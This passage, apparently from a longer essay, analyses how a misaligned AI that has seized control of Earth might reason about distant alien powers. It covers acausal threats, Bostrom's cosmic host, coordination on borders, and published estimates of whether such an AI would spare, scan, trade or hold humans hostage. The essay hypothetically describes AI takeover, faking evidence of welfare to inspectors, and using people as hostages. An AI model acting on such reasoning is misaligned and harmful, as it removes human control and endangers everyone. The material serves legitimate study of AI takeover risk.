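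Suppose the distant power would gain 10 units if the AI gave in to a threat, and lose 1 unit by carrying it out if the AI refused. The threat would be worth making if the chance that the AI gives in were above 1 in 11. A power that could accurately predict that the AI would refuse would therefore expect to lose by threatening it. A power might still threaten it after predicting poorly, or after committing itself before making any prediction. This is the commitment race from the previous section, except that neither side can ever see what the other has committed to.

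A purely causal reasoner has no reason to make such threats, because it knows its victim can't observe them. Only an agent that accepts acausal reasoning has a motive, and that agent should worry that its choice to threaten makes others more likely to threaten it. Oesterheld makes this argument about exploitation in general. This worry would do much less to deter a power that believes nobody else thinks the way it does.

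The AI could protect itself by never thinking about possible threats. It would then also miss possible trades, just as it would miss real warnings if it ignored radio messages.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether distant powers might have something like shared laws. The *cosmic host* is the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent AIs, people running a simulation that we live in, or gods.

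Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. We might be living in a simulation, in which case somebody is running it. If space is infinite or there are many universes, advanced civilizations almost certainly exist somewhere. A powerful god of the kind some religions describe would also qualify, and so would a superintelligence that humans build later. The self-indication assumption raises the probability further, since it favours worlds with more observers.

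A host could exist without shared norms, and Bostrom allows that its members might be in conflict. They could arrive at similar norms by developing in similar ways, by dealing with each other directly, or by modelling each other's choices. A host could influence places it can't reach by changing what it does in places it controls. For example, if the AI wants computers built everywhere, a distant power could build more or fewer of them depending on how it expects the AI to behave.

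Bostrom concludes from this that people should build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen". It would respect the host's norms, cooperate with other powers, and keep only part of its resources for its own purposes. It would not decide alone how much its preferences count, because the host might give one vote to each civilization or one to each joule of energy. Bostrom compares this to following the house rules when you visit someone. There may be a moral reason to follow them as well as a self-interested one.

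Bostrom suspects that a host would care more about whether a new AI cooperates than about its exact goals. Cooperation would be easier if a modest amount of resources could satisfy those goals. Most people would be easy to bargain with because they would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of 100. An AI that always wants more would be harder to accommodate. The host might therefore want humans to solve alignment. But if AIs that escape control nearly always end up with the same goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, the host might prefer that humans fail.

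### Whether aliens would want this or think this way

Bostrom's argument assumes that enough advanced civilizations care about places they don't control, but they may not. Some could stay at home, merge with their surroundings, or wait for the universe to cool. In an infinite universe a few would surely want wider influence, but they might be too few to count as a host. If most powerful civilizations don't belong to such a group, the AI has less to gain from pleasing its members, and it's unclear why their preferences should bind anyone else.

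The argument also assumes that advanced minds reason in compatible ways. Life on Earth gives only weak support for this. Octopuses solve problems and have dexterous arms, but they never developed anything like human technology. Simple habits also often work better than elaborate reasoning in environments that suit those habits. Aliens could be very good at getting what they want without anything we would recognize as a decision theory.

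One reply is that powers able to cross space have solved many of the same engineering problems, which limits how much they differ. They may also rely on AI advisers, which they would have reason to make dependable and easy to check. These pressures might lead to similar policies, but not obviously to evidential reasoning, since a causal reasoner can build spacecraft just as well.

Even if there are norms, the AI needs to know what they are. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than humans at working this out. But the AI will never receive evidence from most of the host, so its conclusions would rest on assumptions about which minds are common, and two equally intelligent AIs could start with different assumptions. A rule that powers obey only because they fear a stronger one could crush them is also a command rather than a norm, and they lose that reason to obey wherever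 the stronger power can't reach.

### What coordination could change about permanent rule

The AI would benefit most clearly from coordinating with powers it eventually meets. The AI and those powers could limit their conduct long before they meet, because each takes its own restraint as evidence that others will be restrained. They might leave occupied galaxies alone, for example, or never experiment with vacuum decay. In the earlier example, 40 powers each had a 1% chance of triggering the decay, which left the AI with only a 67% chance of escaping it. If 30 of them reliably refrained, its chance would rise to about 90%, though the other ten would still endanger everyone.

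Borders are harder to settle this way, because both sides have to choose the same one. With no way to talk, they would need a *Schelling point*, a solution that stands out as obvious. Each side could keep whatever it reaches first, or the border could be halfway between their homes. In the worked example, the homes are 1.5 billion light years apart and the rival started first. The rival meets the AI's frontier 0.5 billion light years from Earth, but the halfway point is 0.75 billion light years away. The first rule would give the space between those two distances to the rival, and the second would give it to the AI.

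Coordination could also protect the AI from a much stronger rival. Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilization that discovers a primitive one, whose resources it could easily seize. The leader doesn't know whether a stronger civilization will one day discover theirs, so sparing the weaker one would be evidence that they would be spared too. A rival that was sure nobody stronger existed would have little reason for mercy, just as someone who knew they were first in the line of givers would have nobody before them to receive from. The exceptions would be if it had committed itself earlier or cared about similar, weaker civilizations elsewhere.

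If rulers with very different goals all adopted the same weighted sum, they would also start to behave alike. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, claims that many different values could each be locked in, but makes an exception for this kind of convergence. It says that institutions that keep investigating philosophy might all come to behave similarly, perhaps because evidential cooperation works. In that case, the claim would be false for those institutions, but it would still hold for a ruler that refused to pursue some lines of philosophy.

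An AI that changed its conduct in this way would not have to change its goals. It might still want nothing but computers, and preserve young planets because it expects to get more computers elsewhere as a result. Safeguards that check its goals for drift would find nothing wrong. The AI would remain in power, but knowing whose values had won on Earth would tell us less about how it would use its galaxies. (How it would treat humans is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

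Such reasoning could even end the AI's rule, but only with the AI's consent. Bostrom gives the extreme example of a superintelligence fully aligned with the host, which would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. An AI that seized power for its own goals is unlikely to be built that way. Its rule could also end without its consent if it were in a simulation, since the operators could switch it off whatever it believed, but then it would never have been a singleton in Bostrom's full sense.

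Outside a simulation, powers that can't reach the AI can't remove it if it ignores them. They could withhold help they might have given to its goals elsewhere. But an AI that reasons causally would not count that as a consequence of its choice, and one that cared only about its own region would not count it as a loss.

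## Working out what happens to humans under the AI's rule

Aliens could affect humans under the AI's rule by meeting the AI, or because the AI expects to meet them. A meeting might free the humans, kill them or change nothing. Unless a silent alien power is already nearby, a meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, so it could affect only humans whom the AI had kept alive until then. But the AI may expect a meeting from the day it takes over. If it thinks aliens might one day ask what became of its makers, it may have a reason to keep humans alive.

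### The price of keeping people alive

An AI with complete power could kill everyone as a side effect of its industrial expansion, even if it didn't hate people. Its factories and power plants could boil the oceans or use up the living world for material. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

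In the running example, the AI could reach 2.5 billion galaxies, and a year's delay would lose it about half of one. That fits Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would probably use well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Preserving the natural environment would take more than keeping people in shelters. Keeping them only as *uploads*, which are scanned minds running on computers, would take the least, and Greenblatt thinks it might use about a trillionth.

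Sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that even a very weak reason to do it could save them from industrial expansion. A weak reason wouldn't help if the AI were extremely impatient, or if it never got around to something so unimportant. People and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities, even those that take little effort. A weak reason also wouldn't stop the AI from killing people during the takeover, when killing them might decide whether it wins.

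### Why the AI might keep its makers

Some people who think about AI takeover suggest that the prospect of meeting another power could give the AI a reason to keep humans alive. A power that meets the AI will want to know how it treats weaker parties when it has nothing to fear from them, and an obvious test is how it treated its makers. Living humans would be evidence of restraint. If the AI had wiped them out, others might take it for a ruthless maximizer and refuse to make agreements with it.

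Keeping humans could also be a hedge against a hostile reaction from the other power, which might be an AI that still serves the species that built it, or might care about species like ours for some other reason. Suppose Earth's AI would lose a million galaxies if that happened. Keeping humans means giving up about half a galaxy, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a hostile reaction by more than about 1 in 2 million.

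The AI would also have to consider powers that want humans dead or that treat mercy as weakness. Its decision depends on how much more likely it is to meet a power that cares about humans than one of these. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to kill a powerless group of humans, which suggests that sparing them is the better hedge, but this is a guess because nobody has met any of these powers.

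Finally, extinction is irreversible, so an AI that isn't sure whether humans will be useful can keep its options open by letting them live. *Message to Any Future AI* advises a young AI against irreversible changes because it may regret them later. A reply to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, written from the point of view of a misaligned AI, accepts this as a reason to keep humans only until the AI has worked out its best strategy. The AI expects to become capable of doing that.

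Thinking harder could resolve most things the AI might be unsure about, but it can't reveal what a particular alien power wants. That uncertainty could last until the two meet.

### What the AI's decision theory implies

An AI that reasons causally keeps humans only if doing so would bring about something it wants. A future meeting with an alien power can give it a reason to keep them, because that power would learn about the humans and react to them. If the AI became sure that it was alone, or that no visitor would care about the humans, it would have no reason left to keep them.

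An AI that reasons evidentially might see sparing its makers as a sign that it is the kind of AI that gets along with other powers. But it might see killing them as a sign that it is ruthless and efficient, and it could believe that ruthless AIs do better. The theory doesn't determine which it should believe.

A functional reasoner has the strongest reason of the three to spare humans, because if its decision procedure spares the weak, a stronger power that uses the same procedure may spare the AI.

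Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, warned in 2022 against seeing too much kindness in this. A functional reasoner cooperates only to get more of what it wants, and only when the other side's action depends on its own. Soares gives the example of an AI playing the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock will "cooperate" whatever the AI does, so the AI should take everything it can.

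He thinks humans who launch an AI they don't understand are in the same position as the rock. They would have launched it whether or not it was going to reward them, so it gains nothing by rewarding them. To get something in return, they would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side of the deal. Anyone who understood it that well could probably build an aligned AI instead.

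The one exception Soares allows is a universe where most of the wealth belongs to powers that punish anyone who exploits a helpless partner. The AI would then have to treat even the rock well, but he doubts that the universe is like that. The case for sparing humans therefore depends on what third parties want rather than on the AI's debt to its makers.

### Would living humans prove anything?

Keeping humans alive would take few resources, which makes it worth doing but also makes it weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy, since untrustworthy AIs may do it too. Suppose half of all AIs are trustworthy, and 95% of those keep their makers alive. If 80% of untrustworthy AIs do the same, finding the makers alive raises the probability that an AI is trustworthy only from 50% to 54%. If it took so many resources that only 10% of untrustworthy AIs did it, the probability would rise to 90%. To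 convince aliens that it was trustworthy, an AI would have to treat humans much more generously than their survival requires.

The AI could also fake the evidence. In the worked example, the two powers meet half a billion light years from Earth. Telescopes at the border would show Earth as it was half a billion years earlier, and could hardly show whether people there were happy. An inspector travelling at half the speed of light would take a billion years to reach Earth. So the rival would have to rely mostly on what the AI's copies at the border told or showed it.

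Even an inspector who reached Earth might learn little. The AI could have altered people's brains to make them smile and praise it, and an alien would have trouble telling this from real welfare. If welfare is easy to fake, other powers may not bother to ask for evidence of it, and the AI then has no reason to produce any.

The AI could broadcast detailed records from the start of its rule. It can't change a signal that has already left, and alien civilizations at different distances could compare the histories they received. That would make it harder for the AI to invent a happy past later, though it could still have staged what it broadcast from the beginning.

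Another objection is that the AI and the other power might inspect each other's minds. A rival that could read the AI's goals directly wouldn't need to infer them from how humans were doing. The AI might also discover that its rival had escaped its own makers and didn't care how other AIs treated theirs.

But inspection may not be reliable enough to replace other evidence. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* discusses the difficulty of proving which program an AI is running now, let alone which one it will run in the future. One method suggested there is to connect measuring equipment to the processor, but this would be hard with an AI spread across millions of galaxies. Living humans would give the rival some evidence, even if weak, without exposing the AI's internal workings.

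The most damaging objection is that the AI could keep records instead of people. It could scan everyone's brain, store the data and use the planet for something else. If an alien power cared about humans, the AI could offer it the scans. Records would preserve most of the option value, though they would be worse evidence of restraint. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares), similarly argues that an AI that values history might preserve human brains, or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive and well.

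A young AI might keep people alive at first because scanning billions of them could take a lot of resources. It would have less reason to do so as its technology improved. Humans might also pose a small danger, since they could build a second AI or side with an arriving alien power. An AI that feared this could keep a few people under tight control.

### The dispute over small mercies

Soares and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano have argued for years about whether a misaligned AI would spare anyone. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* lists several of the main posts in the dispute and says it still feels unresolved. The two men disagree mostly about very small amounts of concern and very small shares of the universe.

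Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly be at least slightly nice to humans, as humans are to animals. He notes that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on all sorts of goals, including the environment and gods they doubt exist. He adds that even unusual decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation can be strong enough when the AI has so little at stake. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

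Soares responds that even one star system is worth a lot to an AI that wants as much matter as possible. He argues that the AI wouldn't need to give one up in case humans had made its release depend on its future conduct, because it could become certain enough that they hadn't. He puts a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, though Ord's count of galaxies makes it closer to 10⁻²¹. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10²¹ takes about as much evidence as correctly predicting 70 coin tosses in a row. Soares thinks a superintelligence could get that much evidence by scanning brains and studying how people made the decision.

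Soares accepts that aliens could trade for our survival, but only by offering something the AI wants. If it wants paperclips, they have to make paperclips. Aliens with enough resources to do that might have many other causes to support, and helping people would usually take fewer resources in places where a friendly AI is already in charge. He considers it more plausible that the AI would kill everyone, store scans of their brains, and later sell the scans to compassionate aliens at its border.

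*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes another way to reward an AI for sparing humans. Any civilizations that solve alignment could use a few planets to simulate AIs that believe they have just taken over, and reward those that spare their makers. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might then spare humans too. The post argues that Soares's objections don't apply to this version, but that it would still be a tragedy if humans kept only Earth.

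Soares doubts that the AI could mistake a simulation for reality. Reality contains far more computing power, so the AI could test its surroundings with calculations too large for a simulation to run. He also asks why the simulation's operators would reward kindness to humans instead of something else. Distant traders may also not know which species needs help. If they can't distinguish us from a thousand equally plausible species, they might offer the AI only a thousandth as much for helping each one.

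Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimates. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared slightly itself or because aliens or other powers would compensate it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and suffices. After allowing for larger motives, he estimates these chances of human extinction:

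| Cause | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. On average, about half the people alive at the time of a takeover would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

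A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that the AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Of that, 5% to 10% comes from trade with aliens, including aliens the AI could never meet. The reader mainly doubts that aliens would care specifically about humans, as the trade requires. Aliens who simply wanted more happy beings could create a trillion of them elsewhere instead of trading with the AI for our sake.

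*John Clark Levin's Shortform* disagrees with Greenblatt about the middle of the range. Humans would fight back, so expanding industry is unlikely to kill them while they stand by. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, any reason the AI has to spare humans must be strong enough to matter during a war with them.

*Resources for Chapter 5*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is more pessimistic than any of these estimates. It says that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly, and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The efficiency argument is strongest against keeping humans as workers and weaker against keeping them for a buyer who wants humans in particular. But such a buyer might accept stored minds, so the AI might still not keep anyone alive in the meantime.

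If the commenter's figures are right, the prospect of aliens adds at most ten percentage points to the chance that the AI has a reason to spare us. The benefit to people would be smaller, since the reason might be too weak to change what the AI does, or might lead it to keep only scans of them. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of his 85% comes from aliens, so his higher estimate doesn't show that aliens matter more.

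### What a meeting could bring

Suppose the AI keeps some humans until it meets another power. In the worked example, news of the meeting would take half a billion years to reach Earth, and rescuers would take about a billion. If Earth had become uninhabitable by then, the humans there would have survived only if the AI had moved them elsewhere. Any humans in early negotiations would probably be people or scans that the AI had carried to its frontier.

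| Outcome for humans | What it requires | Could it be worse than extinction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged behind a border | The AI holds its territory, and the other power doesn't care about humans or can't help them | Yes, if the AI keeps them in misery |
| Traded | The other power wants humans and has something the AI wants | Yes, if the buyer mistreats them |
| Freed | The other power cares about humans and can buy their freedom or take them safely | Unlikely, but they may only get a better ruler |
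| Used as hostages | The other power cares about humans, and the AI expects it to give in to threats | Yes, especially if the AI carries out its threats |
| Killed in a war | Fighting reaches the places where humans live | No, unless they suffer for a long time first |

If the border holds, human life continues to depend on the AI's original reasons for keeping people. People might thrive, or they might survive with no say in their own future. On views that give priority to preventing suffering, a very long and joyless existence could be worse than a quick extinction. Others would consider the permanent loss of human control over the future a catastrophe, even if people's lives were pleasant.

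A settled border could also remove one of the AI's reasons to treat humans well. If the AI kept them only to impress its neighbours, it might stop once every neighbour had signed a treaty. A neighbour that cared about humans could demand their continued good treatment in the treaty, but it would still have trouble checking on their welfare.

The AI would probably give up little in a sale, perhaps one star system or a set of scans. Compassionate buyers might give the people a small region of their own to live in, while others might want them as research subjects or exhibits. Selling scans wouldn't necessarily end the AI's control over anyone, because it could keep copies and sell the same person again.

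Humans would be freed only if the other power cared about more than its own interests. Soares imagines humans with an aligned AI finding a weaker species inside someone else's territory. He would want them to bargain for its protection instead of starting a war. Humans under a misaligned AI would be in that species' position, hoping that another power felt the same way. He tentatively guesses that most aliens would trade only grudgingly and would kill us if we were weak, while a smaller number would be friendly.

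A friendly power that conquered the AI could free people without negotiating, but only if it won without destroying them. If it merged with the AI instead, the terms could include protection for humans. Either way, people who had lived under alien protection or AI rule for a billion years might not regain control of their future, since even a kind new ruler could still make all the important decisions.

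A rival might rescue humans out of compassion, but if the AI knows that the rival cares about them, it can hold them hostage and threaten to hurt them unless the rival gives up territory. Greenblatt warns that such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. The danger is greater if the AI has scans of people, because it could easily create billions of new hostages.

Soares defines a threat as a commitment to harm someone, at your own expense, to make them do something. By that definition, an AI that would otherwise use Earth for material isn't making a threat when it accepts payment to leave the planet alone, but an AI that tortures people only because aliens dislike it is making one. A rival could try to pay only in the first case, which would give the AI less reason to take hostages. But the AI might pretend that it had always planned to destroy Earth. The rival would have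 difficulty checking this, and each payment could encourage another threat.

War would be most dangerous for people who stayed on Earth, which is an easy target. An attacker that didn't know or care about humans would have no reason to avoid hitting the planet. Soares doesn't expect much violence between spacefaring powers, because he thinks they would have reached the limits of technology and would gain more from trade. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a strategy that risks war can still be the best choice for a side that doesn't know what the other will do.

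A rough calculation shows that rescue is unlikely even for the distant descendants of the people alive at the takeover. Greenblatt gives humans a 75% chance of surviving the takeover, and the calculation assumes a 50% chance that the AI then keeps some of them for another billion years. The earlier estimates with six hard steps give an 11% to 26% chance that the AI meets an alien power in that time. If one power in five is friendly and half of those could free the humans, the chance of rescue within a billion years is between 0.4% and 1%. Most of these numbers are invented, but the chance would stay small unless several of them were much too low.

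### Would aliens use the universe better than the AI?

Even if aliens never help anyone on Earth, it could matter who ends up with the galaxies. In another essay from 2022, Soares ranks four possible rulers of the space humanity could have settled. Humans with an aligned superintelligence would use it best, followed by humans who never built one, then a randomly chosen alien species, and finally a misaligned AI. He thinks each step down loses a great deal of value, though he says his numbers are off the cuff.

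Soares prefers aliens mainly because evolution shaped them, as it shaped us. Competition and cooperation might have given them some concern for others, or a taste for something like art or friendship. Developers instead train AI systems mainly to be capable, so Soares expects a misaligned AI to pursue something much simpler and less like anything humans value. It might fill its galaxies with copies of one tiny object.

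Consciousness is another reason. Soares gives only about a 25% to 33% chance that many advanced alien species are conscious, before allowing for large mistakes in his model. But he is about 90% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 randomly chosen superintelligent AIs would be conscious. If only conscious beings can have good lives, most of the AI's territory would then contain no good lives, while the aliens' territory might contain many. Soares leaves open whether an alien civilization without consciousness could still be valuable because of its history and culture.

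Christiano's view of AI makes it less obvious that aliens would care more about humans than the AI would. AI systems learn from human writing, and a misaligned one might keep a little concern for humans. Aliens would have evolved without any contact with us. Similar evolutionary pressures may have given them some of our values, but nobody has observed a second intelligent species, so it's hard to say whether those pressures would matter more than what an AI learns from humans.

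The new owner might also be another misaligned AI, which would probably be no improvement. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves by building a misaligned AI. In a scenario where humans never develop superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually take over, a 30% chance that an AI that escaped alien control does, and a 20% chance that humans keep their space. So if outsiders take over, the chance that they are a misaligned AI is about 38%.

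Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might reverse the ranking. Conscious aliens could produce the worst futures as well as the best, because only beings that feel something can suffer, and some species might be cruel. An unconscious AI that made paperclips would waste the universe without hurting anyone in it. Soares puts the probability of the very worst futures below 0.5% and expects even moderately bad alien futures to be rare. That may not reassure someone who thinks a small chance of enormous suffering outweighs a large chance of happiness.

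By Soares's ranking, the universe as a whole would lose less from an AI takeover if aliens exist. A misaligned AI could waste only the space that Earth's civilization would otherwise get, but even in Cook's example of a crowded universe, that is about 20 million galaxies. Soares therefore rejects the idea that humanity could destroy itself and leave the universe to aliens without losing much. If the nearest aliens were 500 million light years away, he says, a huge region around Earth would go to waste.

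He would still welcome a meeting between aliens and a humanity that had kept control of its future. Humans would get fewer galaxies, but they could gain partners with histories and ideas unlike their own. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also from the supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, supports building superintelligence eventually, but only after people understand it much better. On this view, the reason to object to the AI in the running example is what it would do with the universe, not that it isn't human.
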